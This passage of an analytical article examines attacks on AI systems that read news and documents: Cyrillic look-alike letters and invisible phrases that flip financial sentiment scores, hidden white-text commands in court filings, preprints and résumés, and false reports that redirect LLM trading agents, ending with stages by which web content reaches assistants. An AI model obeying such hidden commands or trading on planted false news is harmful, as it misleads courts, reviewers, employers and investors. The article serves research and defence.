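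Look-alike letters can also hide words from a program. If the manufacturer in the earlier example spelled "loss" with a Cyrillic "o", a program using the LM dictionary would find no match, and the score for the sample sentence would fall from 6 percent to zero. An LLM is more flexible, but it receives the altered word as an unusual set of tokens and may not connect it with the normal spelling.

### One day of altered headlines

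Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, estimated what such tricks could cost an automated trader. Their simulated system traded ten large US stocks, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla, from February 2024 to April 2025, starting with $1 million. One model forecast each stock's next-day price from the previous 50 days of trading. A language model matched each headline to one of the ten companies and then scored its sentiment from −1 to 1. The system averaged each stock's scores for the day, smoothed them over seven days and combined the two signals:

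signal = w₁ × forecast price change + w₂ × seven-day sentiment

The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. The system bought a stock when the signal rose above a threshold, sold it short when the signal fell below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. It traded at the next morning's opening price. After trading costs, trading on price forecasts alone returned 7.9 percent over the 14 months. Adding headlines scored by FinBERT raised this to 19.2 percent.

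The attacker in the study could alter only the headlines about one stock on one day. The researchers tested two techniques separately. In the first, they replaced letters in the company's name with Cyrillic look-alikes so that the software would fail to match the headline to the stock. In the second, they added a short phrase about losses and layoffs that a browser would not display. This was hidden evidence because the phrase contained no instruction. They then reran the simulation for each stock and each day, about 8,000 altered runs by their count.

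The system scored seven of nine headlines about Nvidia on 1 August 2024 as positive and two as negative, with an average of about 0.50. With the hidden phrase added, it scored all nine as negative, and the average fell to −0.89. Because the system smoothed scores over seven days, that one day lowered Nvidia's sentiment score by about 0.20 for a week.

Across all stocks and days, the look-alike letters left 5,957 of 6,012 headlines (99.1 percent) without a match. The attack didn't cause all of these failures, since the system had correctly matched only about 90 percent of headlines before the attack. The hidden phrase reversed the sentiment of 65.6 percent of headlines. That figure probably understates the phrase's influence, because a headline that was already negative could only become more negative.

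Look-alike letters lowered the 14-month return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, and the hidden phrase lowered it by an average of 3.18. The largest loss with either technique was 17.7 points, from altering headlines about Tesla on 28 February 2024. That would have left the system with a return of about 1.5 percent. The losses could be identical if both techniques led to the same changed order that day. The paper's abstract gives the 17.7 points as a drop in annual returns, but the figure covers the whole 14 months.

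An attack could also help its victim. Disguising Nvidia's name one day after the worst case raised the return by 4.58 points. The hidden phrase reduced returns in 77.3 percent of trials, so an attacker trying to harm a particular fund would usually succeed, but not always. The attacker also wouldn't necessarily profit, because reducing the fund's gain doesn't transfer money to anyone else.

#### Why the losses may be overstated

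The average losses are surprisingly large for such a small change. All the headlines over 14 months added 11.3 points to the system's return, but losing one stock's headlines for one day lowered the return by about a third of that on average. Every look-alike attack also changed at least one trading decision, despite the smoothing. This suggests that the simulated system was very sensitive to small disturbances, each of which changed how its money was invested for the remaining months.

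A control would help separate the attack's effect from this sensitivity. The researchers could have deleted the same headlines at random, or added a neutral hidden phrase, and measured how much returns moved. They could also have tested other periods, because any change in decisions is more likely to reduce returns when a system happened to do well in the period tested. Without such controls, the failure rates for headlines are better evidence than the dollar losses.

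#### Other models

Rizvani and colleagues repeated the tests with nine other models. The table shows six of the ten.

| Model | Headlines matched correctly, before | With look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 36.0% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
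| FinBERT | 90.0% | 0.9% | 65.6% |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, was least affected by look-alike letters. Rizvani and colleagues think that it recognised the Cyrillic characters and corrected for them. But reasoning did not always protect a model, since the hidden phrase reversed 86.4 percent of sentiments for o3 Pro, a more expensive version of o3. Some models, including o3, also reported higher confidence after the attack, so a fund couldn't rely on low confidence as a warning.

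In the trading simulation, look-alike letters changed o3's return by an average of 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 for GPT-5 and 4.0 for FinGPT. These figures may be unreliable, because for all nine additional models, the reported percentage of days on which the attack had an effect equals the drop in headline accuracy to one decimal place. The first is a percentage of days and the second a percentage of headlines, so they would not normally match for even one model.

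If the returns are right, the system earned 16.8 percent with the more robust model, o3, when nobody interfered, which is 2.4 points less than with FinBERT. o3 would be the better choice only for a fund that put the probability of a look-alike attack above about three in four. Newer models may well avoid this trade-off. The most recent one in the study was GPT-5, tested in August 2025. Even so, a fund that processes thousands of headlines a day may still prefer a small, cheap model.

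### Who could alter a headline

The simulation starts after the hardest step, which is getting altered text into the news that a trading system receives. Rizvani and colleagues suggest this could happen through a dishonest editor, an intruder who intercepts the text between the publisher and the trader, or, least likely in their view, a breach at the company that distributes the news.

A person with that much access could publish a false headline, as the hackers of the Associated Press's Twitter account did in 2013. Hidden text could go unnoticed for longer because human readers would not see anything to object to. The simulation altered every headline about the chosen stock that day. Several outlets may cover the same company on a busy day, so an attacker would often need access to more than one publisher to do the same. A useful further test would measure the effect of altering only one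 headline among nine.

A company could disguise its name with look-alike characters in a press release announcing bad news, so that software fails to file the story under its stock. This is probably the most realistic version of the look-alike attack, because the company does not need to break into any system to alter its own release, although it would leave evidence in a document with its name on it.

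Ordinary software may not stop altered text once it reaches a system that collects web pages. The researchers examined four popular programs for extracting text from web pages. Scrapy, BeautifulSoup and Cheerio kept hidden passages by default, while newspaper3k removed some of them. None converted look-alike letters to standard ones. Three trading platforms, Backtrader, QuantConnect and OpenBB, also cleaned text too little to stop either technique, and the team warned their maintainers in September 2025. A fund can add its own cleaning step. The researchers wrote one that reversed all the letter substitutions they had used, but an attacker could switch to other characters.

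The team also surveyed people in the industry. It sent 83 invitations in September 2025 and received 27 responses, 20 of them from asset managers and hedge funds. About 70 percent said that firms in their industry commonly or fairly commonly used AI to judge news sentiment or make trading decisions based on news. Nine of the 27 said their own organisations used AI, or planned to, to score news sentiment.

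Fifteen respondents called it "somewhat realistic" that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a wrong trade, and nine called it "very realistic". The question covered manipulated news of every kind, including plain falsehoods, so the answers are weak evidence about hidden text. Sixteen respondents also said that data providers such as Bloomberg or Refinitiv prepare the news their industry uses, which counts against the scenario because the researchers consider these firms the least likely point of attack.

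### Hidden commands in court

Outside markets, writers have hidden text in documents they were already entitled to submit, so they had no trouble getting it to an AI system. The clearest American case is *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut court, had asked for a default judgment, and the chief clerk had refused. On 24 July 2026 he filed a new motion in which he used tiny white text to instruct any AI model processing the document to agree with him and help reverse the refusal.

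A person found the hidden instructions without detection software. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone working for the court noticed unusual white space in two filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, credit Judge Walter Spader, who was reviewing the documents on paper. The judge ordered Elliott to explain. According to Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings*, Elliott hid more text in later filings, including a link to a video and, on the morning of the hearing, a joke. He told the court that the original instructions were an "audit" to find out whether anybody was reading his filings.

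Spader explained that the hidden command affected none of the court's rulings because nobody there reviews filings with AI (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). JetStream, a security firm, adds that the court worked from a printed copy and denied the motion on its merits.

Spader sanctioned the attempt anyway on 6 August. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which the other side can't see or answer. Connecticut had recently adopted rules on AI in court, but they require people to check an AI system's output and don't cover attempts to manipulate its input. Spader therefore relied on the general duty of good faith and the court's authority over its own proceedings. He imposed no fine and let the case continue, but Elliott must now file everything in person on paper.

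Printing removes white text and metadata. But Elliott told 404 Media that pale grey text might survive the clerk's scan, so printing makes it harder to hide anything but doesn't fully prevent it.

404 Media also uploaded the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, and ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked whether the document contained a prompt injection, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single trial, with no copy of the motion without the injection for comparison, and the motion may have been weak enough to fail either way. A model's explanation of its own output is also poor evidence of what influenced it. The article reports no warning from ChatGPT before the reporters asked, which may matter more to a busy clerk.

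#### The Brazilian cases

Spader cited a Brazilian decision from 12 May 2026 in which AI did find the hidden text. Two lawyers had filed an employment claim in a labour court in Parauapebas, in the state of Pará, with a command in white letters on a white background. According to JetStream, Galileu, a generative AI tool for Brazilian courts, identified the command while the judge was using it to review the petition. The headline of the Tom's Hardware article *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* describes the command as a demand for superficial legal scrutiny.

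The court fined the lawyers 10 percent of the claim's value, about R$84,250 (roughly $16,000), and referred them for discipline. Their client still won part of the case, but the Mato Grosso branch of Brazil's bar association (OAB-MT) attributes this to the employer's failure to defend itself, so the hidden command doesn't seem to have helped.

In June the bar in the state of Rondônia suspended a lawyer while it investigated hidden commands in another petition (Rondônia Dinâmica, *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). By September the Supreme Court had its first such case. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that two justices had voted to fine the lawyer, who admitted the tactic and blamed "anguish". One of the justices, Cristiano Zanin, denied using AI to prepare votes.

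In *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema*, Pontes (2026) reported on 1 October that Justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 over hidden commands in a petition. The lawyer was defending a man accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023, when rioters invaded Brazil's Congress, Supreme Court and presidential palace.

Brazilian courts treat the attempt itself as the offence. A technical note by CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, classes hidden commands as a deliberate form of procedural fraud. It argues that the best protection is a judge who uses AI cautiously and keeps control of the decision.

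None of these cases shows that hidden text swayed a judge, but they are a biased sample because courts can punish only what they find. People would be less likely to notice a command that subtly improved a summary than one that left a suspicious gap on the page.

### Research papers and résumés

Academics tried the same trick on peer reviewers a year earlier. Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) identified hidden prompts in 17 preprints (papers posted online before formal publication). Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. The prompts were one to three sentences long, in white or very small type, and asked AI systems for favourable reviews. The reporters found the prompts by examining the papers, and had no evidence that any had changed a reviewer's verdict.

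One author, a professor at Waseda University in Tokyo, defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who hand their work to AI. Elliott similarly claimed to be auditing the court. A neutral test would be to ask the software to include a harmless code word in its response, which would expose reviewers who used AI but wouldn't raise the paper's chances of acceptance. A request for praise also exposes those reviewers, but it raises the paper's chances and benefits the author most when nobody discovers it.

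A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, took the opposite view and said the team would withdraw its paper from a major machine learning conference.

The practice seems to be far more common in hiring. The New York Times's *Recruiters Use A.I. to Scan Résumés* (2025) reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, around 10 percent of those it scanned with AI. Greenhouse, which makes recruitment software, put the share of résumés with such tricks at about 1 percent in the first half of 2025. Both figures come from the companies themselves. The gap may reflect different applicants or definitions, since a scan for any invisible text will also catch old-fashioned keyword stuffing and some formatting accidents.

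It is less clear whether hiding prompts in a résumé helps anyone get a job. Some applicants said hidden prompts got them more interviews, but they had also sent out more applications, and nobody had sent the same résumé to the same employers without the prompt. A proper experiment would add the hidden text to a random selection of résumés and compare the number of interview invitations. Some recruiters also reject anyone they catch using hidden prompts.

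### No confirmed case in a company filing

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of hidden text meant to mislead software in a securities filing or a bank's report. People have discussed the possibility since at least 2022, when Boucher and colleagues suggested that a dishonest company could disguise bad news in its filings so that analysts' search tools would miss it. Rizvani and colleagues quote this suggestion as part of their motivation. It is a hypothesis with no specific company or document behind it, so it is weaker evidence than even an anecdote about a particular filing would be.

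Companies have reasons to avoid hiding text in their filings. EDGAR keeps a public copy of every filing, so a short seller or journalist could find the hidden passage years later. The company would find it harder to explain as a matter of style than leaving out the word "restructuring". It could also face liability under securities law.

But the lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because it's unclear how thoroughly anyone has looked. A researcher could compare the visible page with the extracted text across many years of filings. They would have to exclude the invisible data that the SEC's own tagging format produces, and check separately for look-alike letters, since these are visible on the page.

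## False news aimed at trading agents

A person who invents a news story does not need to hide text, because people and software read the same false words. False reports moved share prices long before LLMs existed, and in one of the best-documented cases investors seem to have believed the report without relying on software.

### A fake press release in 2000

In August 2000 Mark Jakob was losing money on a bet against Emulex, a technology company. He had sold 3,000 borrowed shares at about $80 each, planning to buy them back for less, but the price had since risen above $113. Jakob had recently worked for Internet Wire, which distributed press releases. The SEC (2000) alleged that on the evening of 24 August he emailed Internet Wire under an alias and got it to issue a release in Emulex's name. The release contained false claims that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounts, that the chief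 executive had resigned, and that the company would have to report a loss instead of a profit.

Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 the next morning. The crash began 43 minutes later, after a news service turned the release into a headline. CBS News reported that Bloomberg ran it first and that CNBC, Dow Jones and CBS MarketWatch followed. Over the next 16 minutes investors traded 2.3 million Emulex shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, which cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion. Nasdaq then halted trading, and the price recovered to $105.75 by the end of the day.

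Jakob made more than $241,000 by closing his original bet against the stock during the crash and buying 3,500 shares before the recovery. The SEC sued him six days after the hoax. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and was sentenced to 44 months in prison, according to the SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001).

Neither SEC account mentions automated trading. The timing suggests that investors reacted mainly to news organisations they trusted, since the release itself had been public for most of an hour.

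### The hijacked Twitter account

On 23 April 2013, a hacker group called the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within three minutes, according to an estimate that Wang and Saxena cite, and it recovered about as quickly.

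Software was already reading the news by then. Fortune (2013) described feeds from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that ranked words by sentiment, so that trading programs could add up the rankings to judge a story. The speed of the fall also suggests that computers were involved. What they did is less clear, and people in the industry gave two explanations.

One explanation is that a program started the selling. In the Wall Street Journal article *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading*, Rogow (2013) blamed software that searched trusted sources for combinations of words such as "explosion" and "White House". The software's sales could then have set off other programs that follow price movements. The article presents the keyword program as an established fact, but regulators had not identified any firm that ran one. Its sources were programmers and traders who were apparently guessing about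 other people's software.

The other explanation is that programs stopped offering to buy. The think tank ITIF (2013) quoted a CNBC report in which a person at an algorithmic trading firm said that computers had mostly cancelled orders rather than started trades. When standing offers to buy disappear, even modest selling can push a price down a long way.

Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, found some support for this in data from the Toronto Stock Exchange. They ranked the exchange's member firms by speed, using each firm's behaviour earlier that morning. Immediately after the tweet, a faster firm's standing offers accounted for 11.55 fewer lots (usually 100 shares each) per second than before, relative to slower firms. In the period that followed, they accounted for 46.29 more. Fast firms had withdrawn their outdated offers before anyone could trade against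 them, then posted new ones ahead of everyone else. But the data don't show what the firms read, so their software could have reacted to falling prices elsewhere without processing the tweet.

Karppi and Crawford (2015), in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, considered it difficult to make causal claims about the episode because firms keep their algorithms secret. That caution still seems right. Some automated traders avoided the crash. Rogow reported that their systems looked for confirmation in other verified sources, tweet locations and wider market movements, and stopped trading when they found none.

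### Paid articles about small companies

The Emulex and AP hoaxes were over within a day, but slower campaigns can move prices for months, at least for small companies. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner (2019) studied 171 promotional articles by 20 authors about 47 companies. An undercover industry whistleblower had exposed the articles as paid work, which led to an SEC investigation.

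In the three days after a false article was published, trading volume rose over 50 percent more than it did after genuine articles on the same websites. Among the smallest tenth of companies, share prices rose by an average of 8 percent over six months. Over the course of a year, they lost that gain and ended 2.5 percent below where they had started. In a much larger set of articles that an algorithm had rated for deception, the pattern was weaker for the smallest companies, and there was no price effect for large ones.

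The articles may not have caused the whole 8 percent, because the companies also tended to issue press releases and regulatory filings at the same time. The evidence of harm to honest writers is clearer. *Social Media and Financial News Manipulation* (2023), the published version of the study, reports that after the SEC revealed the fraud, trading in response to all articles on these websites fell, including legitimate ones. For small companies, it fell by 23.5 percent.

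These effects were strongest for companies with many individual shareholders. Individual investors are also the customers to whom brokers now offer trading agents.

### Invented evidence and direct instructions

Wang and Saxena tested what happens when an LLM agent reads the false report and places the order itself. They instructed their small GPT-4o-mini agent to follow price trends and hold one position at a time. For each decision, it receives recent prices, technical indicators (calculations from past prices and volumes that traders use to judge a trend), its holdings, its buying power and a block of news. They ran it on historical data for 15 US stocks, including Apple, Nvidia, Microsoft and ExxonMobil, and collected about 10,000 decisions. They posted nothing publicly and placed no real orders.

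An attack succeeds if it changes the agent's action or the number of shares. Changes to its take-profit and stop-loss prices don't count. To check for randomness, Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times with no added text, and its decision never changed.

They then wrote five texts for each of five kinds of false or slanted evidence, and five for each of four kinds of instruction. They ran every text ten times on every stock.

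| Added text | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific false event | 79.1% |
| A panel of fake technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Several sources that appear to agree | 61.6% |
| A few selected indicators | 52.5% |
| A vague claim about market mood | 50.7% |
| All five kinds of evidence | 61.7% |
| All four kinds of instruction | 13.8% |

About 95 percent of the successes changed the action itself, for example from holding to selling. The rest changed only the number of shares.

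Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the agent's purpose. An instruction to ignore its rules conflicts with the developer's trading policy, so the agent usually carries on trading. A false report doesn't conflict with that policy, because the agent is supposed to act on news. Training the agent to be more obedient to its developer would therefore not protect it from false news, and might make it act on such news more reliably.

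The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of texts differ in other ways. The researchers wrote the false evidence specifically for trading, while the instructions came from general security research. One of the four kinds of instruction tried to make the agent misuse its tools, and this agent has no tools. Without that kind, the average for instructions is 16.2 percent. Some of the evidence texts also contained an instruction, since those that presented a few selected indicators told the agent to decide on those indicators alone. Leaving them out would raise the average for evidence to about 64 percent.

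In these tests the added text also appeared at the end of the input, under a marker labeling it adversarial. The marker might weaken instructions more than it weakens evidence, and the researchers removed it only in a later test of false evidence. The 14 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to prompt injection in general. Wang and Saxena cite earlier work in which direct prompt injection succeeded at least 90 percent of the time against general-purpose LLMs. Even in their own tests, instructions changed more than half of the decisions about Amazon and the AI infrastructure company Nebius.

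The choice of stock mattered more than the kind of evidence. False evidence changed 34 percent of decisions about Microsoft and 87 percent about Amazon. Two short reports of serious trouble among a company's top executives worked in every run on all 15 stocks. Ten runs of the same text on the same stock amount to little more than one observation, so the researchers treated this as 15 successes out of 15, which is consistent with a true rate of 78 to 100 percent for similar stocks.

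### Cues that make a report credible

Wang and Saxena next changed one feature at a time in false reports that had worked well, leaving the false claim itself the same. When they removed the attribution to a source from a report that had changed the decision in every run, its success rate fell to zero. Removing the words that marked the news as urgent had the same effect. Adding a phrase saying the report was unconfirmed cut success by 60 to 80 percent, while changing the length of the text made little difference.

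The researchers conclude that the agent responds more to surface signs of credibility than to the claim itself. This quotable result is also among the study's least supported, because they tested each report on a single stock with five runs per variant. They also note that an earlier study of LLM forecasters found that changing the claimed publisher had no effect.

Giving more weight to a report with a named source is sensible in itself. Investors in Emulex seem to have done the same in 2000, when the crash followed the headline rather than the press release. But a real news service had repeated the Emulex story, whereas the agent accepted the mention of a source and had no way to check it. A filter that examined only the wording would struggle to distinguish false reports from genuine breaking news, because both contain the same cues.

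The agent did check which company a report was about. When the researchers gave it a false report about one company while it was deciding on another, its decision changed only 7 percent of the time. Most of those changes followed news about a related business, such as another technology company when the agent was deciding on Nvidia.

In tests on three stocks, the team surrounded a false report with 12 to 240 other headlines, and the report still changed the agent's decision every time. But the other headlines were general market commentary, recycled from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the false report. In reality, a company would deny a false story about its chief executive, and journalists would report the denial. The tests don't show whether the agent would reverse its decision after reading a denial, or how much it would have lost by then. Wang and Saxena list this as future work,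 and it is probably the most important gap in the study.

### What the agent would have done anyway

On the day of the main tests, the agent would have held its position in ten of the stocks and bought the other five without interference. Fake indicators changed 91 percent of the hold decisions but only 12 percent of the buy decisions. According to Wang and Saxena, a fake panel can easily create a reason to trade where the agent had none, but it can't overturn a purchase the real indicators support.

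Part of the gap may come from how they count success. They describe the fake panels as signalling a price rise. An agent that already intends to buy will still buy after reading them, which counts as a failed attack. The 12 percent therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised the indicators as fake.

The same problem affects comparisons between good and bad news. In a separate test of 22 invented events, a false report that earnings had beaten forecasts changed 71 percent of decisions, while a false report that they had missed changed only 22 percent. An agent that has no shares and doesn't plan to buy any has no reason to act on bad news, so its decision stays the same even if it believes the report. False events of the kind in the main test were the only evidence that often changed decisions in both groups of stocks. They changed 69 percent of decisions where the agent would have held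 and 100 percent where it would have bought.

The results are also weak evidence about investors who already own a stock. When the agent had an open position, it decided to sell with or without false news, whether the position was making a profit or a loss. No attack could change that decision, so the measured success rate was zero. A real agent that kept its shares for longer might be quite easy to trick into selling them.

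When told to trade aggressively, the agent changed 70 percent of its decisions on five stocks, compared with 55 percent at the medium setting and 28 percent when told to be conservative. The conservative setting fully protected its decisions on the three stocks it would otherwise have held. For Tesla and Amazon, which it would have bought that day, the conservative setting protected it no better than the medium one.

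### Other models and unmarked headlines

The main tests were unrealistic because they marked the added text as adversarial, and a false post would arrive without such a marker. Wang and Saxena therefore tested four models on the 12 invented events that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, presenting each event in two ways. One version put the false report last, under the marker, and the other put it first and made it look like any other headline.

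| Model | With the marker | As an ordinary headline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude appeared immune in the test with the marker but not in the test without it. A developer who ran only the marked version would have chosen Claude with far too much confidence. The two versions also put the report in different positions, so it isn't clear whether Claude responded to the marker or the position. Because the researchers had selected the strongest texts, these rates are higher than they would be for an average false headline.

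They also tested two larger OpenAI models on five of the strongest texts from the main test, this time only with the marker.

| Model | False event | Market mood | Fake indicators | Apparent agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4o ignored fake indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its input, but it had nothing to check a false event against. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, was influenced about as often as GPT-4o on average (45 and 44 percent). Wang and Saxena conclude that reasoning is not a defence, but the two models showed opposite patterns. False events changed GPT-5's decisions less than half as often as GPT-4o's, and never changed them for the two stocks that GPT-5 would otherwise have left alone.

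GPT-5's poor result on fake indicators is surprising and may partly be noise. Each figure in its row comes from only 15 or 30 runs. Users can't turn down GPT-5's randomness, so the researchers took the majority of three runs as its normal decision. In the earlier check, GPT-4o-mini never changed its decision without added text, but GPT-5 may differ. Twenty or thirty runs of GPT-5 on ordinary news would be enough to measure how often its decision changes by chance.

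All of these models now have stronger successors. Wang and Saxena argue that small models are justified because trading on news requires speed and low cost. That is reasonable for a program that must trade on headlines before others do, but a customer who connects a general-purpose assistant to a brokerage account may be using a much larger model and be in no hurry. A larger model that can search for a second source before it trades might do considerably better. The improvement would come from the search, because no model can work out from one headline alone whether somebody was arrested last night.

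### Small edits to news about Bitcoin

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower success rate, 26.67 percent. The system starts with real news about Bitcoin and makes small changes, for instance to a figure, a cause or the direction of a price movement. It discards versions that differ too much from the original or that a detector flags. It also tracks which kinds of change have altered the agent's decisions and uses those more often.

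The test covered 60 days in March and April 2023, and the agent made a different decision on 16 of them (26.67 percent). Three other methods of generating false news, which the team adapted for comparison, changed the decision on 9, 10 and 13 days. A lead of three days over the best alternative is weak evidence that the new method is better.

The rate is lower than Wang and Saxena's even though the attacker is more powerful. Liu and colleagues let their system learn from the agent's reactions and insert psychological biases, such as overconfidence, into the agent's instructions. Someone who can only post news could do neither. The agent's decision changed on 16 days with the inserted biases and on 14 days without them.

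The difference is probably due mainly to the text itself. An edited article has to stay close to the real one, which limits how alarming it can be, while Wang and Saxena could invent events that would normally move a share price by at least 2 percent. The agents also differ. Liu and colleagues' agent searches a store of news and remembers earlier days, and 31 percent of the items it retrieved during the attack were genuine, whereas Wang and Saxena placed their false report directly in the agent's input every time. Finally, one study followed a single asset through 60 days, while the other mostly repeated its tests on 15 stocks on the same day.

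Neither figure estimates how often false news would succeed against a real agent. That would depend on how often the agent came across it. Wang and Saxena assumed the agent would see the false news, and Liu and colleagues measured how often it did only within their own collection of articles.

The Bitcoin study also shows that a changed decision may reveal little about losses. The agent earned 23.50 percent over the two months with real news and 22.27 percent under the new attack. The three other attacks raised its return to between 39.86 and 52.73 percent. When the researchers gave the agent a summary of recent price movements and similar periods in the past, the new attack changed its decision on 11 days instead of 16.

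### From a misled agent to a market price

To estimate the financial effect on a victim, Wang and Saxena ran their agent over two months of historical prices for six stocks. The agent had $10,000 of its own money and could borrow another $10,000. A false report of good news led it to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000, roughly 80 percent of its buying power. The amount would grow with the size of the account.

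A single false report made little difference to the final balance, on average less than $130 in either direction. The researchers then repeated the false news throughout the period and compared the final balance with that of an agent that read only real news.

| Company | Repeated false good news | Repeated false bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
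| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

False good news made most of the victims better off, because it pushed them into stocks that happened to rise. Micron accounts for much of the average, which would be $590 without it. But the victims took on more risk than they had chosen. The largest fall in the account's value from its peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average, and nearly 17 points deeper for Microsoft. In a falling market, the same false reports could have cost them a large part of their savings.

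The person who posted the false news gets none of this money. To profit, a manipulator would need to own the stock, or have bet against it, before the agents reacted. That takes capital and a brokerage account, which Wang and Saxena's attacker does not have. The agents would also have to move the price by more than the cost of trading, and the manipulator would have to close the position before anyone corrected the story. Jakob did this in 2000 with 3,000 borrowed shares of Emulex during a 16-minute crash, but his hoax reached almost everyone who followed the company, not just a few people's software.

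The direction of the agents' trades would be fairly predictable. In the test of 22 invented events, 87 percent of the changed decisions went the way the false report implied. In most of the other cases, an agent cancelled a planned purchase after bad news, which would still help someone betting on a fall. For vague claims about market mood, only 52 percent of the changed decisions went the way the report implied.

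It is much less clear whether the orders would be large enough to matter. If 1 percent of Robinhood's roughly 150,000 agent accounts had $20,000 to spend and reacted to the same post the way Wang and Saxena's agent did, their orders would total about $24 million. That is a tiny fraction of a normal day's trading in Apple, but it would severely disrupt trading in a small company with a daily volume of $1 million. However, few agents may be following such a company, and a manipulator would find it hard to build a large position without moving the price first.

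Wang and Saxena did not measure any effect on prices, because the agent's trades do not move the market in their simulation. They roughly estimate that each agent would lose $5 to $20 per order to worse prices in a thinly traded stock, but this relies on an assumption about how much orders move prices. Traders who knew that a report was false would buy from the agents that were selling, which would limit the fall in price and leave the agents' owners with the loss. The paid articles that Kogan and colleagues studied moved prices mainly in very small companies, which fewer professionals watch. Wang and Saxena's 15 stocks are mostly in large companies, where lasting price effects seem least likely.

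### Whether agents react alike

The effect of false news on prices depends heavily on whether agents make the same mistake at once. Human traders usually disagree about news, so sellers can find buyers. Wang and Saxena argue that LLM agents will disagree much less because they read the same public sources, use a small number of models and follow similar instructions. One false post could then lead thousands of them to all buy or all sell within seconds.

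Their main evidence is that the same set of false headlines changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46 to 72 percent of trials, depending on the model. These rates don't show how often all four models changed their decisions in the same trial. That could have happened in as many as 46 percent of trials, or in none. If the models reacted independently, it would have happened in about 14 percent. The researchers could calculate the real figure from data they already have.

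Other results in the paper suggest that agents' reactions vary considerably. Fake indicators changed none of GPT-4o's decisions and 60 percent of GPT-5's. A cautious agent often did nothing where an aggressive one traded, and an agent that already planned to buy reacted differently from one that planned to hold. On any given day, real customers' agents will have different holdings, amounts of cash and instructions, and they will check the news at different times. If some check every minute and others once a day, their orders will arrive over many hours, and the agents that check later may read the correction along with the hoax.

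Evidence on whether LLMs read the same text alike is mixed. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that scores from different models had a correlation of 0.52 on average and 0.85 for sentiment. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two models would place an earnings call on the same side of the average about 68 percent of the time for a typical measure and 83 percent of the time for sentiment, compared with 50 percent by chance. In Rizvani and colleagues' tests, however, the same hidden phrase reversed sentiment about twice as often for some models as for others, so models can differ a lot even on tone.

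Agents are therefore most likely to trade in the same direction after a dramatic and unambiguous report, such as an arrest or a takeover, and less likely to after a slanted article that requires interpretation. Dramatic reports are also the fastest for a company or a journalist to disprove. Herding may be worse among customers of a single broker that supplies one model, one set of instructions and one news feed, because their agents would lack most of the differences that protect a mixed population from herding.

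To test this directly, researchers could give the same false reports to several hundred agents that differ realistically in model, instructions, holdings and timing. They could then add up the orders minute by minute and compare the balance of buying and selling with that on an ordinary day. They would also need to include genuine news of similar importance. If agents also make the same trade at once after a real takeover announcement, the market has a herding problem even without a manipulator, and filtering out false stories would solve only part of it.

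## Planting web content for AI assistants to retrieve

Wang and Saxena put their false report directly into the agent's input. On the open web, a publisher first has to get an assistant to find the page, and the assistant discards most of what it finds before it writes an answer.

### From a question to an answer

Suppose a supplier asks an AI assistant whether the manufacturer from earlier sections pays its bills. The assistant typically answers in five stages, and a publisher can influence each one in a different way.

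- Queries: a model turns the question into several web searches. A publisher can't see these searches, but can cover the topic in words that many of them are likely to contain.
- Search: a search engine returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet of about 25 words. Traditional search engine optimisation works here.
- Selection: software decides which passages the model will read. Clear, relevant passages have an advantage, and a page that the software can't parse drops out.
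- Writing: a model combines the surviving passages into an answer with citations. Wording, apparent authority and agreement between pages matter most at this stage.
- Memory: some assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations. Anyone who gets a sentence saved there may influence answers to questions that the user hasn't asked yet.

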